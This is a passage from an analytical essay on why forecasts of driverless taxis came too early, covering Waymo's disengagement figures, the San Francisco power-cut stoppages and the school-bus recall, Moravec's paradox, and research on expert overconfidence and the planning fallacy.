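| 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 10,000 |

Someone who read the first two reports in early 2017 would have seen a fourfold improvement in a year, or a doubling every six months. At that rate, the cars would have reached the human figure of 265,000 miles during 2019, about when General Motors was promising driverless taxis. But between 2016 and 2020, the cars' figure doubled only about every 19 months, and at that rate it would reach the human figure around 2025.

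Then the figure fell sharply, as Waymo moved much more of its testing to the crowded streets of San Francisco. It was lower in 2024 than in 2020, even though Waymo was by then selling driverless rides in three metropolitan areas. Someone who read only the reports would have thought the company had got worse during the years when it made its most important progress.

Comparisons between companies were worse. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over, but each company decided which takeovers qualified. Google replayed takeovers in simulation before deciding. Cruise tested in the middle of San Francisco, while Waymo did much of its Californian driving in quieter suburbs. Tesla reported very little because the rules did not cover driver assistance. Engineers find rare problems by seeking out difficult situations, but doing so made a company's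 figure look worse than if it had chosen easy roads.

Small samples also made disengagement rates hard to compare. In 2019 the Chinese firm Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo's 13,000. But Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,000 miles, so its true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 8,000 to 49,000.

The reports could show that a company was making fewer errors on the roads it had chosen. Forecasters had little other evidence, and it would have been sensible to put a very wide range around any date they based on these reports.

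### The San Francisco power cut

A per-mile failure rate also treats failures as separate events, but one cause can affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's cars had the same problem that evening.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of San Francisco's December power outage, but a spike in these requests left some cars waiting in the road for an answer. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that this count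 includes only stops of at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have got stuck more than once.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car manually. Stationary Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called the company's emergency line 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

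The requests must have bunched together, because their average rate does not explain the jam. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request, that would have been about eleven a minute between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's 70 or so assistants could have kept up if each request took less than six minutes, though they were also serving other cities. Waymo's staff told the city's supervisors that requests surged in the evening.

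A queue can stay short for a long time and then grow very quickly. Suppose the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 a minute no lasting backlog forms, but at 80 a minute 600 requests are waiting after an hour, and a car that joins the queue then will wait more than eight minutes. Cars that stop in a junction also hold up the cars behind them. Waymo's procedure had probably worked in smaller outages because the assistants could keep up with requests, so those successes were poor evidence that it would work in a large outage.

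Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Brooks puts more of the blame on the engineering, because he thinks the confirmation request was a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it deployed so many cars. Both views seem fair, and a forecaster has to allow for both kinds of failure, because customers buy a service that includes the assistants as well as the software.

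What a car does while it waits also matters, because one car stopped at a junction is a nuisance but a few hundred can cut off a fire station. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system counts as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely during the wait or reaches what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. SAE sets no minimum standard for that condition, and Smith has spent four years trying to get one added.

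Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars cross junctions with dead traffic lights without contacting anyone. This should prevent the same backlog, but it means relying more on the software's decisions.

The stoppages during the power cut barely show in the mileage statistics. Averaged over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026, they come to one every 170,000 miles. Crash statistics leave them out, because a stopped car can delay an ambulance without crashing. Adding cars doesn't provide much more evidence about such failures either, because 800 cars in the same power cut all experience a single event. The evidence depends on how many years the fleet has spent in each city. Even if ten cities had each gone a year without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one failure per city about every three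 years.

### School buses

A software update can also affect every car at once. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

Waymo explained the fault in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. All 3,067 vehicles had the fault. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 citations between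 25 September and 14 November.

The feature and the new prediction method caused this behaviour only when combined. Improving one part of a real car's software can bring back failures elsewhere, so engineers have to keep retesting what already worked. Human drivers have no similar problem, since thousands of them do not pick up the same bad habit in one month. The long-tail model leaves out these returning failures, because it treats a situation as permanently fixed once engineers have fixed it.

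On 17 October, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis improperly passing school buses, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. By late January Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin alone, including at least four after the fix, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

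At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up pupils. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

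Neither agency has reached a conclusion. The accident board said in January that its work could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its findings in early 2027. NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which reviews whether the fix was adequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query opened in November 2026 and covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. If that holds, the company took about six months from the first known incident to get the problem under control.

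Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. It says they pass through thousands of such encounters safely each week, and notes that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Because there are far more human drivers, a useful comparison needs violations per encounter, which Waymo has not given. If "thousands" means 3,000 a week, the 12 citations amount to about one in 1,800 encounters, though citations miss violations that no camera or officer recorded. That would be a success rate above 99.9%, but the violations still brought in two federal agencies.

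### How companies shortened the path

Companies could open a self-driving taxi service before their cars could handle every rare situation. They avoided many of these situations by restricting where and in what conditions the cars drove. Waymo's first public service operated in an area with no snow and few crowded streets. Detailed maps also record the lanes, kerbs and signals in advance, so the software can focus on what moves and what has changed.

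Remote assistance probably saves even more time. If a car recognises 99 of every 100 situations it could not otherwise handle, stops safely and gets good advice, its rate of serious failures drops a hundredfold. That equals 6.6 doublings of reliability, or about three to seven years of progress if each doubling takes six to twelve months. Engineers only have to make the car detect that it is in difficulty, which is often easier than making it resolve the difficulty itself.

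This explains much of why driverless taxis arrived well before the more pessimistic forecasts predicted, while a private car that can drive itself anywhere still does not exist. Karpathy gives the companies less credit, saying that they have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he adds that he doesn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Still, having one assistant for about forty cars is a large change from having a driver in each.

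The shortcuts have limits. During the power cut, too few people were free to answer, and in Austin the answer was wrong. Roadworks, which led to the freeway ban, are particularly difficult because they make the map out of date. When a company expands, it also meets the situations it had left out, so a fast start in an easy place is weak evidence about how fast it will spread.

### Learned driving models

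In the model of the tail, engineers deal with one kind of situation at a time. Since about 2024, companies have relied more on large neural networks that get much of their behaviour from examples of driving instead of hand-written rules. Tesla replaced most of its rules with a trained network that year. Waymo also uses large trained models, with separate checks on the paths they generate.

A newer model that handles one kind of situation may also handle similar ones it wasn't trained on. A car with such a model might understand a stranger waving it down the road, even if its training included no examples of this. Patel suggested to Karpathy in October 2025 that much of the decade spent on self-driving had gone into perception and common sense, which newer models provide with almost no extra work. Karpathy was not convinced. He thinks these models generalise better than older ones but still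 have many gaps.

The long-tail model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If each fix also covers nine related kinds of situation, a hundred fixes cover a thousand kinds, and the failure rate is ten times lower than it would otherwise be. That is one extra nine of reliability, which might save a couple of years. But the next nine still takes ten times as many fixes as the last. That would change only if the models generalised more widely as situations got rarer, and they have the fewest examples of rare situations. Drago Anguelov, a senior researcher at Waymo, said in 2021 that coping robustly with cases that have almost no examples was still an open research problem.

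The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Waymo took more than five years to reach its first five metropolitan areas, then expanded to about fifteen in under a year. This suggests that a new city now takes much less work, though more money and more cars would also have helped. Its cars in California, however, stopped for remote assistance as often per mile in the summer as in the spring. Two quarters is very little data, and the company was moving onto new roads at the time, which could have hidden a real improvement.

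No company publishes failure rates for successive versions of its software on the same roads, so outsiders cannot tell whether learned models have shortened the doubling time or only produced one large gain. Brooks thinks the key figure is how often the cars need human help, because that will determine whether the services make a profit.

As fleets grow, the remaining failures will become more visible. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each car drives as far as before and fails as often per mile, the public will see five times as many incidents. To keep the number of incidents level, Waymo's cars would have to drive five times as far between failures.

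## Why seeing and reacting look easier than they are

The rare situations that hold driverless cars back are mostly ones that people handle without thinking. A driver who sees an officer wave her past a red light simply goes, and she would struggle to explain how she knew the wave was for her. Forecasters may have predicted driverless cars too early because they judged how hard driving would be to automate by how hard it feels to do.

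### Moravec's paradox

The best-known version of this idea is Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) observed that computers had disappointed most at the things people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In a 1988 book that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

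Around 1970, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers that could already solve calculus problems. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recalls that the reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

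Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly, but this wasn't apparent until computers did it better. People overlook the older skills because every human and most animals have them. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, remarked that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

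Moravec also tried to measure the gap. He estimated in 1976 that the human visual system carries out about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as detecting edges, each on an image of a million points. One such operation took at least 160 seconds on the PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, so the machine was too slow by a factor of

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

He cut this roughly tenfold because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of a picture. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that the brain's visual areas compute as intensively as the retina.

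*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) finds the evolutionary explanation incomplete. Basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil thinks evolution refines a skill only if it is both old and very important for survival. He also calculates that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while a record of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. Evolution could therefore have supplied the brain's design, its way of learning and some instincts, but adults must have learned most of what they know about the visible world from experience.

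Erdil also suggests that seeing looks easy because people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Almost anyone can cross a crowded room without bumping into people, so it seems easy, while chess seems hard because a few players are so much better than the rest. He describes the whole account as speculative.

### From an easy feeling to an early date

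The argument that this misled people about driverless cars has six steps:

1. People see and react to traffic with little conscious effort.
2. They cannot observe the mental work involved.
3. They judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it feels to them.
4. Seeing and reacting are much harder for machines than they feel, so people underestimate the difficulty.
5. Driving consists largely of seeing and reacting.
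6. Forecasters relied on this feeling when they named dates, so their dates were too early.

The first two steps are hardly controversial. Mitchell treats the third as a common fallacy in thinking about AI, and *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises it as mistaking subjective difficulty for objective difficulty. Minsky corrected it by saying that "easy things are hard".

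Mitchell shows that eminent researchers have made this mistake. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that everything interesting in thought takes longer than a tenth of a second, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person "less than one second of thought". Much of driving consists of such tasks, so anyone who applied Ng's rule to it would have expected driverless cars soon. We can't tell from a few quotations how common the mistake was.

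The sixth step is the weakest. Engineers who worked on the cars could consult records of what the software had failed to recognise, so they did not have to rely on how driving felt. Driving also feels much the same to everyone who does it, so that feeling should push everyone's forecasts in the same direction. It can't explain why executives named 2020 or 2021 when most specialists at the 2014 symposium were far more cautious. It may help explain why investors and the public believed the executives.

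### The Summer Vision Project

Writers on the paradox often cite a 1966 episode at MIT. In the popular version, Minsky told an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what the camera saw. Other versions are more ambitious. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) describes a plan to solve most of the open problems in computer vision that summer.

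The plan in the surviving original memo was more modest. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed using the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert divided the programming among eleven named people, with Sussman coordinating the meetings. In July they would analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces, set against a plain background. In August they would move on to objects with more complicated surfaces, such as cigarette packets, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a program that named objects by matching them against a list of known ones.

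The group did produce software. Lamport (1966) documented his share of it that October in the 25-page *Summer Vision Programs*. Lamport, who later became famous for his work on distributed computing, has since said that he does not remember the document and that it is of no technical interest.

Robots at MIT and Stanford still took hours to find a few blocks in the early 1970s, which suggests that even Papert's goal for July was hard to meet outside carefully arranged scenes. Three years after the memo, *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) was still describing the laboratory's vision work in detail. Papert thought it reasonable to attempt cups and tools by the end of August, which was very optimistic. But he was dividing work among summer staff, so his dates may have been targets, and nothing in the memo suggests he expected to finish all of computer vision by the autumn.

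### Experts predicting beginners

The third step is a claim about how people estimate difficulty, and the closest experiments tested how people predict other people's performance. In 1999 Pamela Hinds published two studies in which people with different amounts of experience predicted how long beginners would take to do a task. One task was learning to use a mobile phone, including saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a training company, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated how long a beginner would need.

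In the second study, Hinds controlled how much experience each participant had, and those with more experience still made worse predictions, so the kind of person who becomes an expert doesn't fully explain the result. She also tried several ways of correcting the experts' estimates, with little success. People with intermediate experience predicted best, and PBS's *Four secrets to lift the curse of expertise* adds that they can often help a beginner more than an expert can.

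Everyone with normal sight is an expert at seeing, and nobody remembers learning to do it, so Hinds's effect could be even stronger for vision than for telephones. But her participants were predicting how people with hands, eyes and language like their own would perform over a few minutes, while a forecast about driverless cars covers years of engineering on a machine with none of these. The experts in her studies also had little besides their own experience to guide them, while an engineer on Google's cars in 2015 saw the failures every week.

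Hinds's finding about intermediate experience suggests looking for forecasters who have recently struggled to make a machine see. The three people in the industry who told Christiano that his ten-city forecast was crazy had that experience, and they were right. But Chris Urmson had it too, and he hoped self-driving cars would arrive soon enough that his son would never need a driving licence.

### Hinton and the radiologists

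Geoffrey Hinton, whose research group set off the modern boom in neural networks, made a similar forecast about another perceptual skill, reading medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

On a narrow reading, he was not far off. In January 2020 a team led by Google researchers reported in Nature that its software had read mammograms more accurately than six American radiologists. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women later used software to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists and which needed one. Results published in 2025 showed that this arrangement found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. By then American regulators had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that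 use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

But these products typically handle one kind of scan or look for a few findings, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Demand for radiologists has grown. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals offered about 1,200 radiology training places in 2025, a record.

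Mousa also cites an older study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software cut all of this work by 44%, as it did for mammogram readings in Sweden, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time (0.36 × 0.44). If the number of scans grew by 3% a year, the extra work would absorb that saving in about six years.

Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even with those qualifications, his advice on training was bad, because doctors who began the five-year specialist training in 2017 qualified in 2022, during a shortage.

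Hinton's forecast about reading medical scans fits poorly with the claim that effortless tasks mislead people, because reading a chest scan takes years to learn. He seems to have relied on how fast image recognition was improving, and on software's ability to learn from far more scans than a person ever sees. An expert can therefore make much the same error without being fooled by how easy a task feels. The comparison with driving still partly holds, since in both cases the software performed well on a clearly defined part of the job years before it could do the rest.

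### Experts who knew the paradox

Almost every AI researcher in 2016 must have known that perception was difficult. *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars* (2014), a blog post, applied the paradox to the cars before most of the missed promises were made. According to the post, the linguist Steven Pinker considered the paradox the most significant discovery AI researchers had made.

Moravec was too optimistic even though he knew about the paradox. In 1976 he thought the millionfold gap in computing power could close in ten years. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, some of which would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In the same essay, he complained that each new approach to robotics produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. He knew that perception was hard, but he thought robots mainly needed faster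 computers. Erdil estimates that a single modern AI chip roughly matches the brain in raw processing power, yet robots that cook dinner are still not in general use.

By 2016, experts also had good reason to think the hardest part was over. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group got about 15% of the pictures wrong, compared with 26% for the next best entry. By the end of 2015 the best error rate was below 4%. Karpathy, who later joined Tesla, had tested himself on 1,500 of the pictures and got about 5% wrong.

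It was sensible to raise expectations after such rapid improvement. Detecting cars and pedestrians became much easier, and the companies could not have built their taxis without that progress. Still, 4% is a very high error rate for a car. At that rate, a camera taking ten pictures a second would misread one every two and a half seconds on average. This overstates the danger, because a car sees the same cyclist in many successive frames, and many ImageNet errors were confusions between similar things, such as dog breeds. But the contest also didn't test for much of the information a car needs, including how far away an object is, how fast it is moving and what might be behind it.

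Nobody seems to have systematically asked the 2016 forecasters why they chose their dates, so it is hard to tell how many thought the ImageNet results had resolved the paradox. Ng's one-second rule suggests at least one leading researcher did.

### Seeing a lorry and understanding a delivery

Working out what other road users were doing may have been a bigger remaining problem than detecting them. In November 2025, for example, a Waymo kept trying to pass a delivery truck outside Rodney Brooks's house. The street was steep and had so little room that two cars could rarely pass each other. The truck faced uphill, and its driver was using a hand-operated jack to get a heavy pallet onto the tail lift.

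As Brooks notes, the truck would eventually drive off up the hill, not reverse down it, so it made sense to turn round. To reach that conclusion, a driver has to recognise a delivery, guess that it will take a while and know which way the truck will leave. She also has to understand that a man who walks straight towards her car wants her to go back. She would do all this in a second or two and would probably say she simply saw that the road was blocked.

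However, the example does not clearly separate the two skills. Brooks also says the car had not detected the truck's driver at all, which would be an ordinary failure of perception. He inferred this from how the car moved. A car that had detected the man but misjudged the gap might have moved the same way, so only Waymo's logs could show which happened.

The school-bus violations of 2025 are clearer evidence, because Waymo's cars stopped correctly and then moved off because of a wrong prediction. The Cruise accident of 2023 is counterevidence, because it involved a perception error. Both kinds of error still occurred years after the ImageNet results.

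People also read intentions without effort and can't explain how they do it, so this account extends Moravec's paradox. On this view, experts saw machines catch up with people at naming objects but overlooked the skill of reading intentions, which was just as hard to notice.

### The selection of examples

Moravec's paradox has always had critics. Newell called it a myth in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. But nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from, and researchers mostly discuss only two of the four possible combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard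 for machines.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Noughts and crosses, judging how bright a picture is | Playing football, folding clothes |
| Hard for people | Chess, searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting share prices |

Tasks that are easy for both are too dull to mention, and those that are hard for both offer little progress to report. An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, with 400 easy for both, 400 hard for both, and 100 in each of the other two boxes. Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines then have a correlation of

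(400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / (500 × 500) = 0.6

so what is hard for people is usually hard for machines too. Someone who looks only at the 200 tasks in the other two boxes will find a correlation of −1, which is a perfect paradox.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that people forget the cases that match their expectations. It gives protein folding as an example of a task that is hard for both people and computers, but Mitchell counts it among the major advances of deep learning. Tasks can change category, and the list of things said to be hard for machines tends to change after each breakthrough. Narayanan points out that people stopped citing image recognition as an example once it began to work. In 2021 Mitchell still listed holding a conversation as hard for machines, but chatbots now do it fluently.

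The paradox is therefore a poor guide to what machines will do next. Narayanan thinks it has falsely reassured people about robotics, which could advance as suddenly as vision did. Someone who relied on it in 2018 to rule out driverless taxis would have been proved wrong within a few years.

His criticism weakens the claim about forecasters less. If how easy a task feels is unreliable evidence of how hard it will be for a machine, then people who expected driverless cars soon because driving feels easy reasoned badly, whether or not the paradox holds in general.

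Erdil's version at least makes testable predictions. He expects machines to take over a task sooner if, after the same training, the best people are far better at it than the typical person. In December 2024 he predicted that software engineering and the abstract parts of research would be automated before plumbing, surgery and car repair. That order looks right so far. Driving fits less well because it depends heavily on perception and quick reactions, yet Waymo was already selling driverless rides when he wrote.

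Narayanan prefers to distinguish closed domains, which have fixed and complete rules, as in chess, from open ones, where unforeseen situations can arise. A city street is an open domain, but detailed maps and limits on where and in what conditions a car drives make it partly closed. In 2016, a forecaster using this distinction would have expected driverless taxis in a well-mapped suburb before a family car that could drive itself anywhere, but could not have used it to predict when either would arrive.

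## Overconfidence and optimistic planning in expert judgement

Hans Moravec understood how hard perception is for machines, yet he expected robots to be cooking dinner by about 2010. Forecasters can evidently know a subject well and still name a date that is too early. Psychologists have studied two errors that could affect experts in any field: people are too sure of what they know, and they expect their own projects to go to plan. Either error could explain a missed date, but only the second would make forecasts too early in particular.

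### Confidence and accuracy

In the standard experiment on calibration, people answer questions with two options, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, and say how likely each answer is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that people are typically right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%. When they say they are certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time, and they are willing to bet money on those answers.

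In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether expertise helps people assess probabilities. They gave 500 questions to eight researchers and assistants who studied such judgements, including themselves, and to twelve people recruited through a state employment office.

| | Untrained people | Calibration researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74% | 68% |
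| Answers that were right | 68% | 75% |
| Answers given as certain | 22% | 8% |
| "Certain" answers that were right | 85% | 97% |

The researchers knew that people are usually overconfident, and they overcorrected. All eight were underconfident, and as a group they were no better calibrated than the untrained people. Somebody who concludes from the missed 2020 dates that experts always promise too much could easily overcorrect in the same way.

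Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also split the questions into easy and hard halves. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, a drop of about 24 points. The untrained people's confidence should have dropped as far, but it fell only roughly nine points, about 37% as much. The researchers' confidence fell about 60% as much as it should have. People therefore tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. The untrained people's confidence would have roughly matched their accuracy on a test where they got 78% of the answers right.

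Predicting when a new technology will arrive is hard, so the effect suggests that people will be too sure of their predictions. It gives no reason to expect those predictions to be too early rather than too late.

### Is the hard–easy effect real?

Part of the effect can come from how researchers sort the questions. Suppose all the questions on a test are equally difficult. Ten people answer each one, and each person has a 70% chance of being right and correctly reports 70% confidence. By luck alone, five or fewer people will be right on about 15% of the questions, and nine or more on another 15%. A researcher who calls the first group hard and the second easy will find people at least 20 points overconfident on the hard questions and at least 20 points underconfident on the easy ones, although everyone was perfectly calibrated.

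Lichtenstein and Fischhoff knew about this problem and defined difficulty in advance, by how close together the two populations, distances or dates were. The effect was still large, but they accepted that it could partly be regression to the mean. A person's confidence is an imperfect guide to how hard a question is, so average confidence will tend to vary less than average accuracy, even if she is not generally overconfident.

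The scale can also make people look overconfident. Someone who knows nothing about a two-choice question should answer 50%, which is the lowest number the scale allows, so she can only err by giving too high a number. A quiz-writer who likes surprising facts will also make sensible people look overconfident, because the clues they usually rely on suggest the wrong answer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had secretaries pick the questions from almanacs and told them to avoid deceptive ones, which should have reduced this second effect.

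The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than it appears in the raw numbers, and it is weak evidence of how overconfident a particular engineer was about cars.

### Why experts can be more accurate but no better calibrated

Forecasting a date is more like estimating a quantity than answering a two-choice question. In experiments on such estimates, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. In most of these experiments, only 30% to 60% of the ranges contain it.

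McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether knowing more about a subject reduces overconfidence. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals, and asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained each answer. Half the questions were about the university, such as the share of its students who were graduates, and half were about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not easily explain the results.

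On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

| | Typical error of the central guess | Range given | Truth falls inside | Range needed for 90% |
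|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 points | ±6 | 45% | ±16 |
| Novice | 20 points | ±12 | 45% | ±33 |

The expert's central guess is twice as good as the novice's, so she is worth asking. But both their ranges are too narrow and need to be nearly three times as wide.

Experts did slightly better than students on questions that asked for a quantity (43% against 36%). McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the very large numbers in some industry questions, for which the students' ranges were much too narrow.

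Earlier studies of professionals found similar hit rates. Advertising, petroleum and money managers gave 90% and 95% ranges that typically contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. Auditors did far better, with 98% ranges that contained it 93% of the time, but the experimenters had given them detailed training and let them revise their answers. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* reports that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident overall than nonexperts, although they were at least as confident in their wrong answers.

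McKenzie and colleagues then asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth 75% of the time, but they did so only 44% of the time. The students' predictions for novices were much more accurate. People may misjudge experts because they can see immediately how narrow a range is but may wait years to find out whether it was right. A client would probably rather hear "2020 or 2021" than "some time between 2018 and 2040", which sounds like ignorance.

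These participants were estimating facts that somebody already knew, and few of them made such estimates for a living, so the numbers may not carry over to forecasts. If they do, overprecision about a technology that people expect soon can produce large misses that look like optimistic bias, even when the central guess is reasonable. Suppose an engineer says at the start of 2016 that she is 90% sure driverless taxis will open between 2018 and 2022. A range nearly three times as wide, centred on 2020, would run from 2014 to 2025, but 2014 has already passed. The taxis could therefore open at most two years before her original range, but decades after it.

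When the outcome can fall above or below the forecast range, overprecision can also hurt people who expect too little. McKenzie and colleagues mention an American manufacturer that based the size of a new factory on its marketing staff's range of likely sales. Demand exceeded the range, and the factory could not meet it.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished information about the project itself, such as the work left to do and the order of the steps, from information about how long similar projects took. Planners tend to use the first kind and neglect the second.

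Large projects are a poor test of this idea because their promoters may deliberately give early dates to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, therefore studied people with much less to gain. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they expected to submit.

| Date asked for | Average prediction | Share who finished by then |
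|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than the students' average worst-case estimate. That figure is too low because it leaves out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later.

The predictions were still useful for judging which students would finish first, since those who named later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77). Chris Urmson's March 2016 forecast similarly predicted the correct order in which places would get self-driving cars, but it put the first date too early.

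In a second study, Buehler and colleagues checked whether students were naming dates they hoped for rather than expected. They asked 104 students to predict when they would finish ordinary tasks such as an essay or a bicycle repair. The researchers told some of the students that the aim was to test the accuracy of their predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure of meeting their dates for academic work, and they met 37% of them. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

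The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. General Motors took about 2.2 times as long to get driverless taxis running in a dense city as it had predicted in November 2017. In December 2015 Musk predicted complete autonomy in about two years, but Tesla took more than nine just to open a taxi service with an employee on board. Unlike the students, the companies were attempting something nobody had done before and had investors to impress, so the planning fallacy cannot fully explain their larger errors.

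### Obstacles that are not in the plan

When planners imagine how a project will unfold, they go through the steps they know about. In one study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible problems, and only 1% were about past problems.

Each particular obstacle is usually unlikely, so it seems reasonable to leave it out. The mistake is to leave them all out. Suppose that 20 different things could each delay a project by six months, and that each has a 5% chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance that none happens is

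0.95^20 ≈ 36%

so the project will probably suffer at least one of them, and the average delay is six months. A date based on the plan alone assumes that all 20 will be avoided.

A planner at Ford in 2016 would probably not have listed as risks a pandemic, or Volkswagen joining and then leaving the venture that was building the cars. Either would have seemed a far-fetched reason to forecast 2023 instead of 2021. Some surprises help, such as the jump in image recognition in 2012, but few allow a project to finish years ahead of schedule.

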